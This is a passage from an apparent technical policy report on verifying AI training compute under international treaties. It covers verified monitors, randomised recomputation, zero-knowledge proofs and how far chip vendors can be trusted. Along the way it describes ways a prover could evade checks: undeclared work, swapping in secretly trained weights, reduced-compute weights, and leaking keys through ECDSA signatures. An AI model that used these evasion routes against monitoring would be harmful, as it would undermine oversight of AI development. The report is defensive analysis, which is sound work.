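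The second part of the estimate assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing about as fast as it did up to 2025, when NVIDIA's installed total was growing by a factor of 2.3 a year. If growth slows, old chips stay competitive for longer. Displaced chips can also still be used. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 320 of them can perform 10^24 operations in ninety days, so enforcing a treaty limit that low requires an inventory of old chips or a monitor that fits them, rather than relying on them to become obsolete.

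Retrofitting would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think a project costing between $10 million and $100 million could have a network-card version in use within 2 to 4 years if integration proved easy. They estimate that designing the guarantee processor itself would take 10 to 40 person-years. If integration proved difficult, the project would have to wait for the accelerator vendors.

### What a proof adds

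Auditors who read and test a monitor's code may still miss a rare combination of inputs. Formal verification instead uses mathematical proof to show that a program follows a precise description of what it should do, called a specification, whatever the inputs. In its simplest form, the theorem is

behaviours of the program ⊆ behaviours the specification allows

A small program called a proof checker confirms each step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

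The best-known example is seL4, a small operating system kernel that can also serve as a separation kernel. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its C code always follows its specification, the first such proof, to their knowledge, for a complete general-purpose kernel. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly language. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, says the proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of C. At that rate, a proof for a million lines of code would have taken about 2,300 person-years, which helps explain why designers who wanted a proof had to keep their systems small.

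The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on supported processors by checking the machine code it produces. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, faults may still remain in handwritten assembly, boot code and the parts that manage the processor's caches and address translation. The seL4 project also lists DMA among its assumptions. GPUs and network cards in an AI server use DMA constantly, and a device that can write anywhere in memory could overwrite a proved kernel. The designer has to restrict those devices with other hardware or give the monitor its own memory.

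Proofs can also cover the hardware. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes a proof that, for any sequence of instructions, a small open-source processor performs the same memory operations as its official instruction specification. lowRISC also published a version of the proof for Ibex, the main processor in the open security chip OpenTitan. Together with a proof of the software, such a proof would leave fewer unproved layers beneath a monitor.

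NVIDIA uses formal verification too. Petrie and Aarne write that security logic on the GPU's small processors "appears to be formally verified", citing AdaCore, which sells tools for the SPARK programming language. Verification should reduce the risk of accidental bugs in the firmware that existing GPU attestation depends on. But a government that distrusts NVIDIA would need the source code, the specification and the proof to check the result for itself.

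Proofs have become much cheaper since Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make them so. In October 2026, Anthropic announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, made with the verification company Theorem. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, an article on the Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, reports that Anthropic's model Claude turned existing tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points into the libraries would not crash under stated conditions. The proofs cover the compiled RISC-V machine code, and a separate tool, Rocq, checked them. One bug Claude found during this work appeared only with an image file of about 64 megabytes, which ordinary testing was unlikely to try.

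Those proofs apply to single-threaded programs in a simulated Linux environment, and mostly rule out crashes. An operation meter could pass the same kind of check and still count wrongly. Google DeepMind went further with the encryption library of the messaging app Signal, proving that the compiled code matches a full specification of its cryptography. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that AI agents wrote the 5.3 million lines proving that the machine instructions behave as specified. The agents flagged 1% of the codebase for human review.

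It is therefore now reasonable to require a full proof for a compute monitor of a few thousand lines. The work of proving also limits a monitor's size less than it once did. A better reason to keep the monitor small today is that people still have to read the specification and agree that it describes what they want, and rival governments will each want their own experts to do so.

### AI and the price of a large trusted base

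AI has also become much better at finding flaws, which makes unproved code more dangerous to rely on. In a test by Anthropic, models tried to rediscover 21 known bugs from the source code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The newer models remembered some of the older bugs from their training data, which may explain part of the improvement. But on the nine bugs that no model recognised, the scores still rose from zero to one to five.

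AI can also turn flaws into working attacks. In another Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit for Firefox's JavaScript engine in 181 of 250 attempts, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 managed two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* notes that each attempt began with a known crash and that the testers had removed some of the browser's defences. The result is still relevant to a prover who has found a crash in a monitor's firmware and has months to work on it in private.

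A smaller monitor is less likely to contain an exploitable flaw. Suppose each line of code has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a flaw that an attacker can find and exploit, independently of the other lines. A monitor of 10,000 lines then has about a 90% chance of having no such flaws, while a system of 10 million lines has about a hundred. If better AI lets attackers find and exploit ten times as many flaws, the monitor's chance of having none falls to 37%, and the large system has about a thousand. Even then, the monitor's developers can realistically hope to fix or rule out every flaw.

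Defenders can use the same tools, and a vendor that checks its code before release may find a flaw first. But repairing a flaw takes longer than finding it. Each fix changes the firmware's hash, so auditors have to examine the new version, the parties have to accept a new reference value, and the prover has to install the update on every machine. A large trusted base would need such fixes continually, and between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its fix, a prover can exploit the flaw while its attestations still look valid.

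Small, open code can have security flaws too. Anthropic's AI review also found a flaw that could have let Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips, run unverified firmware. The developers fixed it before Anthropic published its report.

### Where a correct monitor gives a wrong answer

A proof can't show that the specification is right. Suppose the specification requires the meter to count operations in the GPU's matrix units, and the prover moves part of its work to the general-purpose units. Even a fully verified meter will leave that work out. Metz, in *After reinventing maths, can AI fix software bugs?*, makes the general point that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use a program. The seL4 project likewise warns that users may expect behaviour its proofs don't cover.

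The proof may also describe a slightly different program from the one that runs. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model generated a particular reply. It exists as a paper, a formal protocol and running code, and Anthropic doesn't promise that the three match, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Someone has to compare them by hand, and a treaty monitor would need the same comparison, preferably done by each party separately.

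The hardware that runs the proven software can also malfunction. For example, the voltage attack on secure boot can defeat a signature check even when a proof shows that the software always performs it. Even lowRISC's hardware proof covers only the design, so it can't show that a factory built that design without adding anything.

A verified monitor can still produce wrong results if its inputs are false. If an accelerator's counter reports half the true number of operations, the monitor will undercount them even though its arithmetic is correct. Malformed inputs can also enter through code that nobody has proved correct. The program lean-zip, described on the blog kirancodes, has proofs for its compression and decompression but not for the part that reads the archive's structure. It ran out of memory and crashed on a 156-byte file whose contents were listed as several exabytes. In a compute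 monitor, the equivalent part is the code that reads network packets, which come directly from the prover.

Some rules are too complicated for a small monitor to check. It can add up operations or count linked accelerators, but a rule against reinforcement learning above a certain scale requires it to recognise reinforcement learning in whatever form the prover writes it. Rice's theorem shows that no program can answer such questions correctly for every possible program. Recording what actually ran avoids this limit but produces a lot of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, or a gigabyte per second for a cluster of 100,000.

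Programs that check other programs also tend to contain bugs. Linux's eBPF verifier checks whether code can run safely inside the kernel, and Anthropic's researchers found more than 100 bugs in it. A compute monitor that analysed the prover's code would have a similar task, and the prover would be looking for code that the monitor wrongly accepts.

Petrie and Aarne suggest having a locally run language model review the logs. No one can verify a language model the way Klein and colleagues verified seL4, but a separation kernel could at least confine it to a partition that receives the logs and can send out only "pass" or "fail". That would help protect the prover's secrets but not the verifier, because a prover that found a way to fool the model would receive a correctly signed "pass".

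## Checking untrusted hardware instead of trusting it

A small monitor is too slow to repeat everything an AI chip does, but it can repeat a few randomly chosen pieces of the work and compare the results. A prover that can't predict which pieces will be checked risks being caught each time it falsifies one. The verifier can then rely on the monitor without having to trust the AI chip. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to the 1990s, when researchers used spot checks to find out whether remote computers had skipped their tasks.

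### Commitments, samples and odds

The prover's machine divides its work into pieces and hashes the inputs and result of each one. It then hashes these hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the new hashes until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and its last hash, the root, commits the prover to every piece. To reveal one piece out of a million, the prover hands over that piece and the 20 hashes that connect it to the root. The monitor repeats the computation from the stated inputs and compares its result with the stated one.

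Suppose a fraction f of the pieces are false. A random check picks a true piece with probability 1 − f, so n independent checks all pick true pieces with probability (1 − f)^n. The monitor therefore finds at least one false piece with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of the pieces are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance of detection. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks give a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of detection takes 3/f checks, where f is the fraction of pieces that are false.

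The total number of pieces doesn't appear in the formula, so limiting the share of false work takes no more checks on a huge cluster than on a small one. But on a cluster that performs 10^27 operations, even 0.1% is 10^24, the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A verifier who wants to detect a fixed amount of hidden computation therefore needs more checks as the cluster grows.

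These odds hold only if the prover can't predict the samples, so the monitor needs a random-number generator that the prover can't influence. The prover must also commit before it learns anything about which pieces will be sampled. Otherwise it could do those pieces honestly and invent the rest. Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until the whole job is finished before checking any of it, because a prover that watches early checks may learn which kinds of piece the verifier tends to choose.

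The pieces that the prover declares must also cover all the work. Sampling from them can show that a declaration is false, but it will miss any computation that the prover never declared.

### Counting operations across a cluster

The interlocks in the flexHEG design can add up the operations behind a model only if each one has a reliable count for its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne separately propose a check that could supply this count without trusting the chip. The server declares each operation to the guarantee processor as it happens, such as the multiplication of two particular matrices. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes about 2MNK operations, so the count can be calculated from the matrix dimensions. The guarantee processor then recomputes a random part of the result to check that the accelerator did what the server declared. It has to copy the inputs before the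 accelerator overwrites them, and any hidden state in the accelerator that affects the result makes the check harder.

Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be as fast as one of a Blackwell chip's 192 multiprocessors, which would give it about 0.5% of the chip's computing power. They assume that an accelerator runs roughly ten kernels (small GPU programs, each typically one large mathematical operation) per second. At that rate, the guarantee processor would take 19 seconds to repeat one kernel in full and could repeat 4,500 a day. If the prover falsified 0.1% of its kernels, the monitor would have a 99% chance of finding out within a day. A processor a tenth as fast would need about a week to reach 95%, which may be soon enough for a training run that lasts months.

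With a local count available, the interlocks can send their logs ahead of the data. They keep a separate log entry for each accelerator. After a restart clears an accelerator's memory, its entry starts at zero under a new session ID. When data leave the cluster, the interlock signs a certificate containing the log.

The certificate needs the full log because someone may later combine two files. Suppose that, in units of 10^22 operations, one file's log lists A = 5 and B = 3, and the other's lists B = 4 and C = 2. Adding the two totals, 8 and 6, gives 14, but the logs show that this counts B's first 3 units twice, since they went into both files. The correct total is 5 + 4 + 2 = 11.

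The log records the hash and size of any data brought in from outside the cluster, so that an auditor can later confirm where the data came from. Petrie and Aarne would allow small amounts, such as users' questions, without explanation, but the log has to keep a running total of their size. Otherwise a prover could bring in a partly trained model a little at a time.

A prover could also exploit a long transmission by computing something new after the log has been sent and appending it to the data. To prevent this, the interlock logs an allowance for further operations in advance and stops the transmission if the accelerator exceeds it. The log can still miss work that produced no message. If a thousand accelerators attempt a problem and only the successful one sends its answer, the log omits the other 999 attempts, even though the developer may have needed them all to get one success.

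### The instructor and the executor

Rerunning part of a large model may take more computing power than any small trusted device has. In that case, the verifier can divide the job between an instructor, which is small and trusted, and an executor, which is an ordinary AI accelerator that nobody has to trust. The instructor receives the prover's claim that a model turned input x into output y. It gives the executor the model and x, but not y. When the executor returns a result, the instructor compares it with y.

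The executor does not have y, so even a corrupted one cannot copy it, and the obvious way to produce a match is to do the computation. The instructor only has to manage files, check signatures and compare bits, so it can be small enough for formal verification. The executor sees the prover's model and data, so the prover will want the executor in a sealed audit room.

Withholding y doesn't help if the prover and the executor produce the same wrong output. A prover that secretly used a model that needs less compute could arrange for a corrupted executor to use it too, and the two results would match. A flaw that a vendor built into both machines' chips could have the same effect. The instructor can mix in jobs with known answers, a method that Jin and colleagues report from volunteer computing. However, a flaw that only a rare input triggers would probably go undetected. Using executors from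 different vendors is a better defence, provided honest executors all give the same answer.

### Auditing a fine-tuning run

Jin and colleagues built a system of this general kind, AF-Tune, for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a proprietary model (train it further) on their data. The customer chooses the data and settings but never sees the model's weights. The provider trains on ordinary GPUs outside any TEE. Only the CPU's TEE, which does the checking, has to be trusted.

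A CPU's TEE can't hold a whole large model, so AF-Tune divides the training into a grid of blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers over a few training steps. The provider stores and hashes the values at the block's edges, which are the data passing between layers in both directions and the weights and optimizer state before and after the steps. Those values determine everything inside the block, so the TEE can load one block, recompute it and compare the results. The output of one block is the input of the next, so if every block is correct, the whole training run is correct.

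| Model | Extra training time | Data stored per 2,048 training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (language) | 11–28% | 179–304 GB |
| Llama-3.1-8B (language) | 18–36% | 131–201 GB |
| DINOv2-Giant (vision) | 25–83% | 10–35 GB |
| ViT-Large (vision) | 26–71% | 2–7 GB |

The lower figures come from using larger blocks, which have fewer edges to hash and store but each take longer to check. For Qwen3-14B, the time to check one block rose from 30 to 122 seconds. Storage could become a serious expense, since even the lowest figure for that model is 87 terabytes per million samples. Running everything inside the TEE would be much worse. Even for the small ViT-Large, it took 31 times as long as normal training.

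Jin and colleagues also calculated the chance of detecting several attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, assuming that the attacker falsifies as few blocks as possible.

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
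| Poisons 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Replaces every layer at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Changes 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Sampling works well against a provider that skips work to save money, because skipping work makes many blocks false, but it works much less well against a single alteration. This is a serious weakness for compute verification, because a prover could train a model in secret and then swap its weights into a declared run, falsifying very few blocks. The verifier should therefore also compare the declared work with the time and power the chips used, since the secret training must have taken some of both.

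AF-Tune also assumes that the CPU's TEE is sound, and Jin and colleagues leave attacks on it out of scope. A prover that owns the server can break such a TEE with equipment costing under $1,000. A treaty verifier could keep the grid of blocks but would need a checker that is harder to break, such as an instructor with its own executor.

### When honest machines disagree

The main objection to recomputation is that two machines may get different results even when both run the computation correctly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. With four significant digits, for example, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1000, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1001. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPUs or software versions split them differently. A verifier who compares only hashes of the results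 can't tell whether the results were nearly the same.

AF-Tune deals with this by comparing the numbers themselves and accepting small differences, so a cheater could hide small changes within the tolerance. Jin and colleagues found that with bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounding differences during honest inference could be as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter the model's output. They recommend using at least 32-bit numbers to check inference. Training was safer because, even in bfloat16, an attacker had to change the weights by orders of magnitude more than the rounding error to tamper with them usefully.

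*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) removes the differences instead of tolerating them. Its software library, RepOps, makes every GPU add the terms of each sum in the same order, while computing separate sums in parallel. This slowed the one-billion-parameter version of Llama by about 60% on an A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory. For the eight-billion-parameter version on a larger A100, it added 98% to inference time and 126% to fine-tuning time. Training the smaller model on a low-end T4 took 374% longer. RepOps worked only on single GPUs and with 32-bit numbers, whereas developers usually train large models on many GPUs with fewer bits per number.

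Once honest machines produce identical results, settling a dispute takes very little computing. In Verde, a client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their final hashes differ, the client compares hashes from earlier in the run to find the first training step where they diverged, then the first operation within that step. The client recomputes only that operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The procedure identifies cheating if at least one provider is honest, but it at least doubles the computing the job requires, and every provider needs the model and the data. That may be acceptable to a cloud customer, but rival states would not share their models with each other.

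The cost of exact agreement has fallen since then, at least for inference. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* reports identical results, down to the last bit, from unmodified versions of two widely used inference programs. To reproduce a result, the verifier needs to know

- the model of GPU,
- the exact weights,
- how the prover divided the work among GPUs,
- the software versions, and
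- the batch size, meaning how many requests the GPU processed together.

Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one whole number per pass through the model. The exception was software that used atomic additions, in which parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. In these experiments, only certain programs for models with weights compressed to integers used them.

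The verifier may not need the same hardware as the prover. The paper describes an emulator that runs on ordinary CPUs and reproduces every rounding step of an NVIDIA GPU. It matched the feed-forward layers of a small language model exactly on four kinds of GPU, and in a test of the attention layers none of 71 million values differed. A verifier who distrusts NVIDIA could therefore recheck its GPUs' arithmetic on another company's processors. The paper estimates that tens to hundreds of CPUs would be enough for strong statistical assurance. Checking 3,200 samples, for instance, would give a 96% chance of catching a prover that misreported 0.1% of its inference.

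Rounding often changes with batch size, so a prover that adds undeclared requests to a batch may leave evidence of them in the rounding of the declared results. However, some batch sizes gave identical results, and newer software removes this evidence by making results independent of batch size.

Training is less settled, because these experiments covered only inference. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights, and a step that combines the adjustments from many GPUs. Both may use atomic additions, though deterministic replacements exist. Earlier software that made inference results independent of batch size reduced throughput by about 20%, but DeepSeek-V4's developers report very little slowdown from their own batch-independent and deterministic software. A treaty could require such software for declared training runs, and the overhead now looks much lower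 than Verde's figures suggested.

### Replacing the hardware with a proof

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a computation is correct without revealing private data. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the computation or trust the machine that did it. The prover writes the computation as a large set of equations, commits to all the intermediate values, and answers random challenges that false values would almost certainly fail. Sumcheck, a technique for checking long sums such as the entries of a matrix product, reduces a claim about a sum of 2^n terms to n short rounds of challenge and answer, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds.

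Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one takes a lot of computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists the computing requirements that developers had reported by November 2026. The systems differ in security level and number format, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| What the proof covers | Size of model (parameters) | Time to produce it |
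|---|---|---|
| One pass over 2,048 tokens of text | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| Text generated by Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 1 second per 53 tokens on one H100 |
| One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 seconds on one A100 |
| A test of a finished model | 13 billion | 131 seconds on one A100 |

Xia and colleagues measured the time needed to prove one layer of inference on a seven-billion-parameter model and found it was 249 to 341 times as long as running the layer. For a fine-tuning step that changed only a small added part of the model, proving took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long. This is partly because many proof systems calculate with numbers about 256 bits long, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16. The proof must also account for every intermediate value, and a single fine-tuning step can need more memory than a 40-gigabyte GPU has.

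Proving a full training run is harder still. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and carries state from each step to the next. If proofs took 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, proving a run of 10^24 operations would take 10^27.

Sampling greatly reduces the computation needed for proofs. Xia and colleagues suggest that providers commit to their intermediate results as they work and prove only randomly chosen steps. If 0.1% of inference is false, detecting it with 95% probability requires 3,000 proofs. At 803 seconds each, these would take 28 days on one A100, or one day on 28 A100s. At the rate reported for Gemma 4, proofs for the same amount of text would take about 32 hours on one H100. Sampled proofs of inference are therefore already practical for some models, and they don't require any executor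 to see the prover's data.

Another way to avoid the overhead is to prove something about the finished model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes proofs that a model has a claimed property, such as a certain score on inputs that an auditor chose. Because these proofs concern only the finished model, their size doesn't depend on how long the training lasted, and a verifier can't use them to determine how many operations the training took.

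A valid proof can also mislead the verifier about how much computation was done. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which the provider keeps the model's declared size but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. A prover could use such a model to account for chips that were actually used for secret training. Recomputation might not expose the deception either, because the full calculation would give the same answer. The verifier would have to examine the committed weights or test whether the model is as capable as its size suggests.

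Checking a mathematical proof still requires trusting the proof software. Xia and colleagues found that a revised version of one proof program did not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so altered weights still passed. The equations also usually describe a version of the model that uses whole numbers, whose output may differ slightly from what the GPU produced with ordinary rounding. Some proof systems rely on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break, but others use only hashes.

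A proof also does not show which chip did the work or what else that chip did, so the verifier still needs an inventory of the hardware and a record of what went in and out of it.

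## Establishing what the vendor can do and for whom

Recomputation and mathematical proofs can show that declared work is correct, but the verifier still has to find out which chips exist, where they are and what firmware they run. Most existing ways of doing this rely on the vendor. A vendor can make mistakes, and it may also mislead the verifier or the prover for its own reasons or because a government orders it to. The designer should therefore work out what the vendor could do, what might cause it to, and which party would suffer.

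### Six powers

The vendor of an AI chip typically designs its logic, installs its keys, signs its firmware, issues and revokes its certificates, publishes the reference values, and runs a service that checks attestations. It could use these powers to vouch for a false claim, refuse to vouch for a true one, spy on the prover, or disable the prover's chips.

| Power | Vouching for a false claim | Withholding a true claim | Spying | Disabling |
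|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the logic | A counter undercounts after a secret trigger | Chosen chips stop signing | The chip hides secrets in its signatures or traffic | The chip has a hidden shutdown command |
| Installing keys | A copied key signs for a chip that is elsewhere | A chip leaves the factory without a working key | An impostor receives data meant for the chip | Possible if the chip needs a key to start |
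| Signing firmware | A signed version reports false totals | A signed version stops reporting, or the vendor won't sign a repair | A signed version copies data out of memory | A signed version refuses to run |
| Issuing and revoking certificates | A key on a laptop gets a real certificate | A sound chip loses its certificate | A fake TEE gets a certificate, and the prover sends it a model | Key brokers refuse the chip |
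| Publishing reference values | The list includes bad firmware | The list omits good firmware | The list includes a version that leaks | The prover has to install new firmware or fail every check |
| Running the checking service | A bad report gets a "pass" | A good report gets a "fail" or no answer | The service logs which machines exist and when they run | Key brokers wait for a "pass" that never comes |

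Whoever designs a chip's logic can make the chip leak secrets through its ordinary signatures. Each ECDSA signature contains a number r that depends on a random number k, which the chip picks. To leak one byte, the chip can try new values of k until the last eight bits of r match that byte, which takes about 256 attempts. If it first scrambles the byte with a key that only the vendor has, the signatures look random to everyone else. The 256-bit key that decrypts a prover's model weights would fit into 32 signatures, or about a month of daily attestations. A vendor that can predict k can calculate the chip's own private key from a single signature and then sign anything in the chip's name.

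Signing firmware is the vendor's most flexible power, because it works on chips already sold and the vendor can aim an update at one customer. If the prover declines the update, the vendor can remove the installed version from its reference values, and the prover's attestations will then fail until it installs the update. This would look like an ordinary security update to an outsider.

A false "pass" harms the verifier, while spying and shutdowns harm the prover. Withholding a true claim usually harms the prover too, because an honest company appears to be cheating if its chips suddenly fail attestation. A vendor that favours the prover therefore mainly threatens the accuracy of the report, while one that favours the verifier mainly threatens the prover's secrets and machines.

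### What might make a vendor fail

The vendor's interest is usually in selling chips. Suppose that covering up for a customer would protect $5 billion in sales and that exposure would cost the vendor $100 billion in lost business. If the vendor keeps the $5 billion either way, a chance of exposure above 5% is enough to deter it. Reputation can therefore be a strong safeguard if someone outside the company has a realistic chance of discovering the cover-up.

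Self-interest can also affect what a vendor says about its abilities. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, gave to MIT Technology Review. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could do it, though never in writing. NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. A verifier should therefore ask someone other than the vendor what a chip can do, because the vendor would have to do any work required.

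An order from the vendor's government changes the calculation, because refusing it could be expensive. Suppose refusal would cost the vendor $150 billion, perhaps through lost export licences. In Asharov and Orlandi's condition, ε > (S − H) / (S − F), the payoff from honesty H is now −150. With the other figures unchanged, S is 5 and F is −95, so ε would have to exceed 1.55. A probability can't exceed 1, so the risk of exposure can't keep this vendor honest.

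Governments have asked for this kind of help before. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write and sign special software so that the FBI could get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way in. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company statement from August 2025, recalls the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It was meant to give the government access through keys held in escrow, and researchers found basic flaws in the design. Customers could judge both cases because they were public, which would not be possible with a secret order.

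A single employee or thief can use the vendor's powers without the vendor's consent. In 2022 hackers broke into NVIDIA and leaked two of its certificates for signing Windows software, along with their private keys. Other criminals then used them to sign malware. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. A stolen key for GPU firmware would be more serious for compute verification, because every chip that accepted the key would run the thief's firmware. The vendor and the verifier would both want the key revoked, but the vendor might want to keep the theft quiet.

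Honest mistakes can do as much damage. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) warns that one bad software release can make a whole fleet unsafe at once, and that a faulty attestation signal can cause sound hardware worth millions of dollars to be rejected. Large AI clusters have almost no spare parts, so many false failures at once could leave an entire cluster idle. If this happened to a prover under a treaty, its government might reasonably suspect that the vendor had done it on purpose.

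A verifier is more likely to discover an honest mistake than deliberate tampering. A design mistake usually affects every chip of the same model, so a laboratory can find it on chips bought anywhere. A bribed employee or a vendor under orders can tamper with only the chips bound for one customer, and tests on other chips will not detect it. Test samples should therefore come from the prover's own racks.

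### Whose side the vendor is on

The best case is a vendor that is independent of both parties. Its chips, keys and services remain in the trusted set, but a false report requires the prover to cheat and the vendor to help or fail. The Trusted Computing Group similarly says that collusion in cloud services is less likely if different companies make the hardware and operate it. If a verifier estimates a 20% chance that the prover wants to cheat and a 5% chance that the vendor would go along with it, the risk of collusion is 1%.

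Cloud companies increasingly design their own chips. Google trains its Gemini models on its own TPUs, and Amazon has its own AI chips, called Trainium. When such a company is the prover, it controls the keys that certify its hardware, so a signed attestation gives the verifier little more assurance than the company's word. The verifier has to assume that the prover holds all six powers, and get its evidence from inspectors, recomputation or devices that the company doesn't control. The prover's own trusted set gets smaller, because it doesn't have to trust an outside vendor not to steal its models.

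When a developer rents these chips, the verifier has a vendor that is separate from the prover. But the developer depends on one company as both vendor and cloud operator, and that company may also be the developer's competitor.

A vendor can also be a separate company with a financial stake in the prover. A few cloud companies and AI developers buy a large share of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, and NVIDIA has invested in several developers. The trusted parts are the same as for a vendor with no such stake, but cheating by the prover and failure by the vendor are no longer independent events. The vendor has the most to lose by exposing its largest customers, which are also the ones able to carry out the largest secret training runs. A regulator can reduce this risk by making the vendor disclose its investments and by running the checks on the regulator's own computers.

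In the last position, the vendor is subject to the law of one of the two states. In Cankaya's threat model for AI agreements, each government forms a single coalition with all its domestic companies. A vendor inside one coalition can't be a neutral witness between the two, because the government that wants a false report can also order the vendor to sign it. In the earlier example, the risk of a false report backed by the vendor rises from 1% back to 20%.

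| Prover | Vendor | Verifier | Who has reason to distrust the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | NVIDIA | US regulator | The verifier, if the developer is a major customer |
| American cloud company | The same company | US regulator | The verifier |
| American developer | NVIDIA | China | The verifier |
| Chinese developer | NVIDIA | United States | The prover |
| Chinese developer | Huawei | United States | The verifier |

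In each of the three cases between the United States and China, one side has reason to distrust the vendor. Buying from a third country would not necessarily help, because American export rules cover many chips that foreign companies make with American technology.

The coalition assumption is probably too pessimistic about how companies behave. Apple fought its own government in court, and employees sometimes talk to journalists. But a rival government can't tell a real quarrel from a staged one or rule out a secret order. So it is reasonable to design verification to withstand the coalition, and to treat any disagreement inside it as an additional chance of detection.

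### The dispute over backdoors

The 2025 dispute between China and NVIDIA shows how this looks from the prover's side. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with American export limits. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the US government had allowed H20 sales to resume about two weeks earlier. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA had mature technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down its chips. It also referred to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* notes that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

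NVIDIA replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In its August statement, it argued that kill switches would help hackers, because anyone who could trigger one could turn off hospital scanners and air-traffic systems as well as AI clusters. It compared a GPU kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It approved of optional monitoring software that the customer knows about and controls.

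Somebody would have to examine the H20 and its firmware to settle whether the chip has a hidden feature. An anonymous expert's statement or NVIDIA's denial is not enough. The denial also describes the chips as they were in 2025. NVIDIA signs the firmware, so it could add tracking or a shutdown command later, and a new law could require it to. A Chinese buyer therefore has reason to worry even if the denial is true.

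The exporter and the owner also see the same feature differently. A location check reassures an American official who wants to know that a chip is still in Malaysia, but the owner sees a foreign company's device reporting on its data centre.

### Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025 NVIDIA announced opt-in monitoring software for GPU fleets, later named Fleet Intelligence, which customers would install themselves. The company repeated that its GPUs had no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let these customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export-control agency. NVIDIA said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000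 data-centre GPUs.

A small program called an agent runs on each server. As NVIDIA describes it, the agent continuously sends readings such as power use, utilisation and errors to NVIDIA's cloud service. Every day, or on request, it also collects firmware measurements from the GPU, signed under NVIDIA's certificate chain. The agent sends these to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. Before the software's release, TRT World reported that the software would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs.

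NVIDIA thus holds all six powers in this system. It has made the agent open source, so customers can read the code and see what data it sends. It also says the agent is read-only and can't change a GPU's settings. These protections are useful to the customer but do little for an outside verifier, because the agent runs on an operating system that the customer controls. NVIDIA mentions GPU signatures only for the firmware measurements, so a dishonest neocloud might be able to falsify the utilisation readings, the data most relevant to an operation count.

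NVIDIA can infer a lot from the readings if nobody has falsified them. Weeks of high, steady utilisation and heavy traffic between thousands of GPUs suggest a large training run, even though the agent doesn't collect the model or the data. A company that receives such readings from neoclouds around the world could learn who is training what size of model and when. Anyone who broke into its service, or a government that demanded the records, could learn the same.

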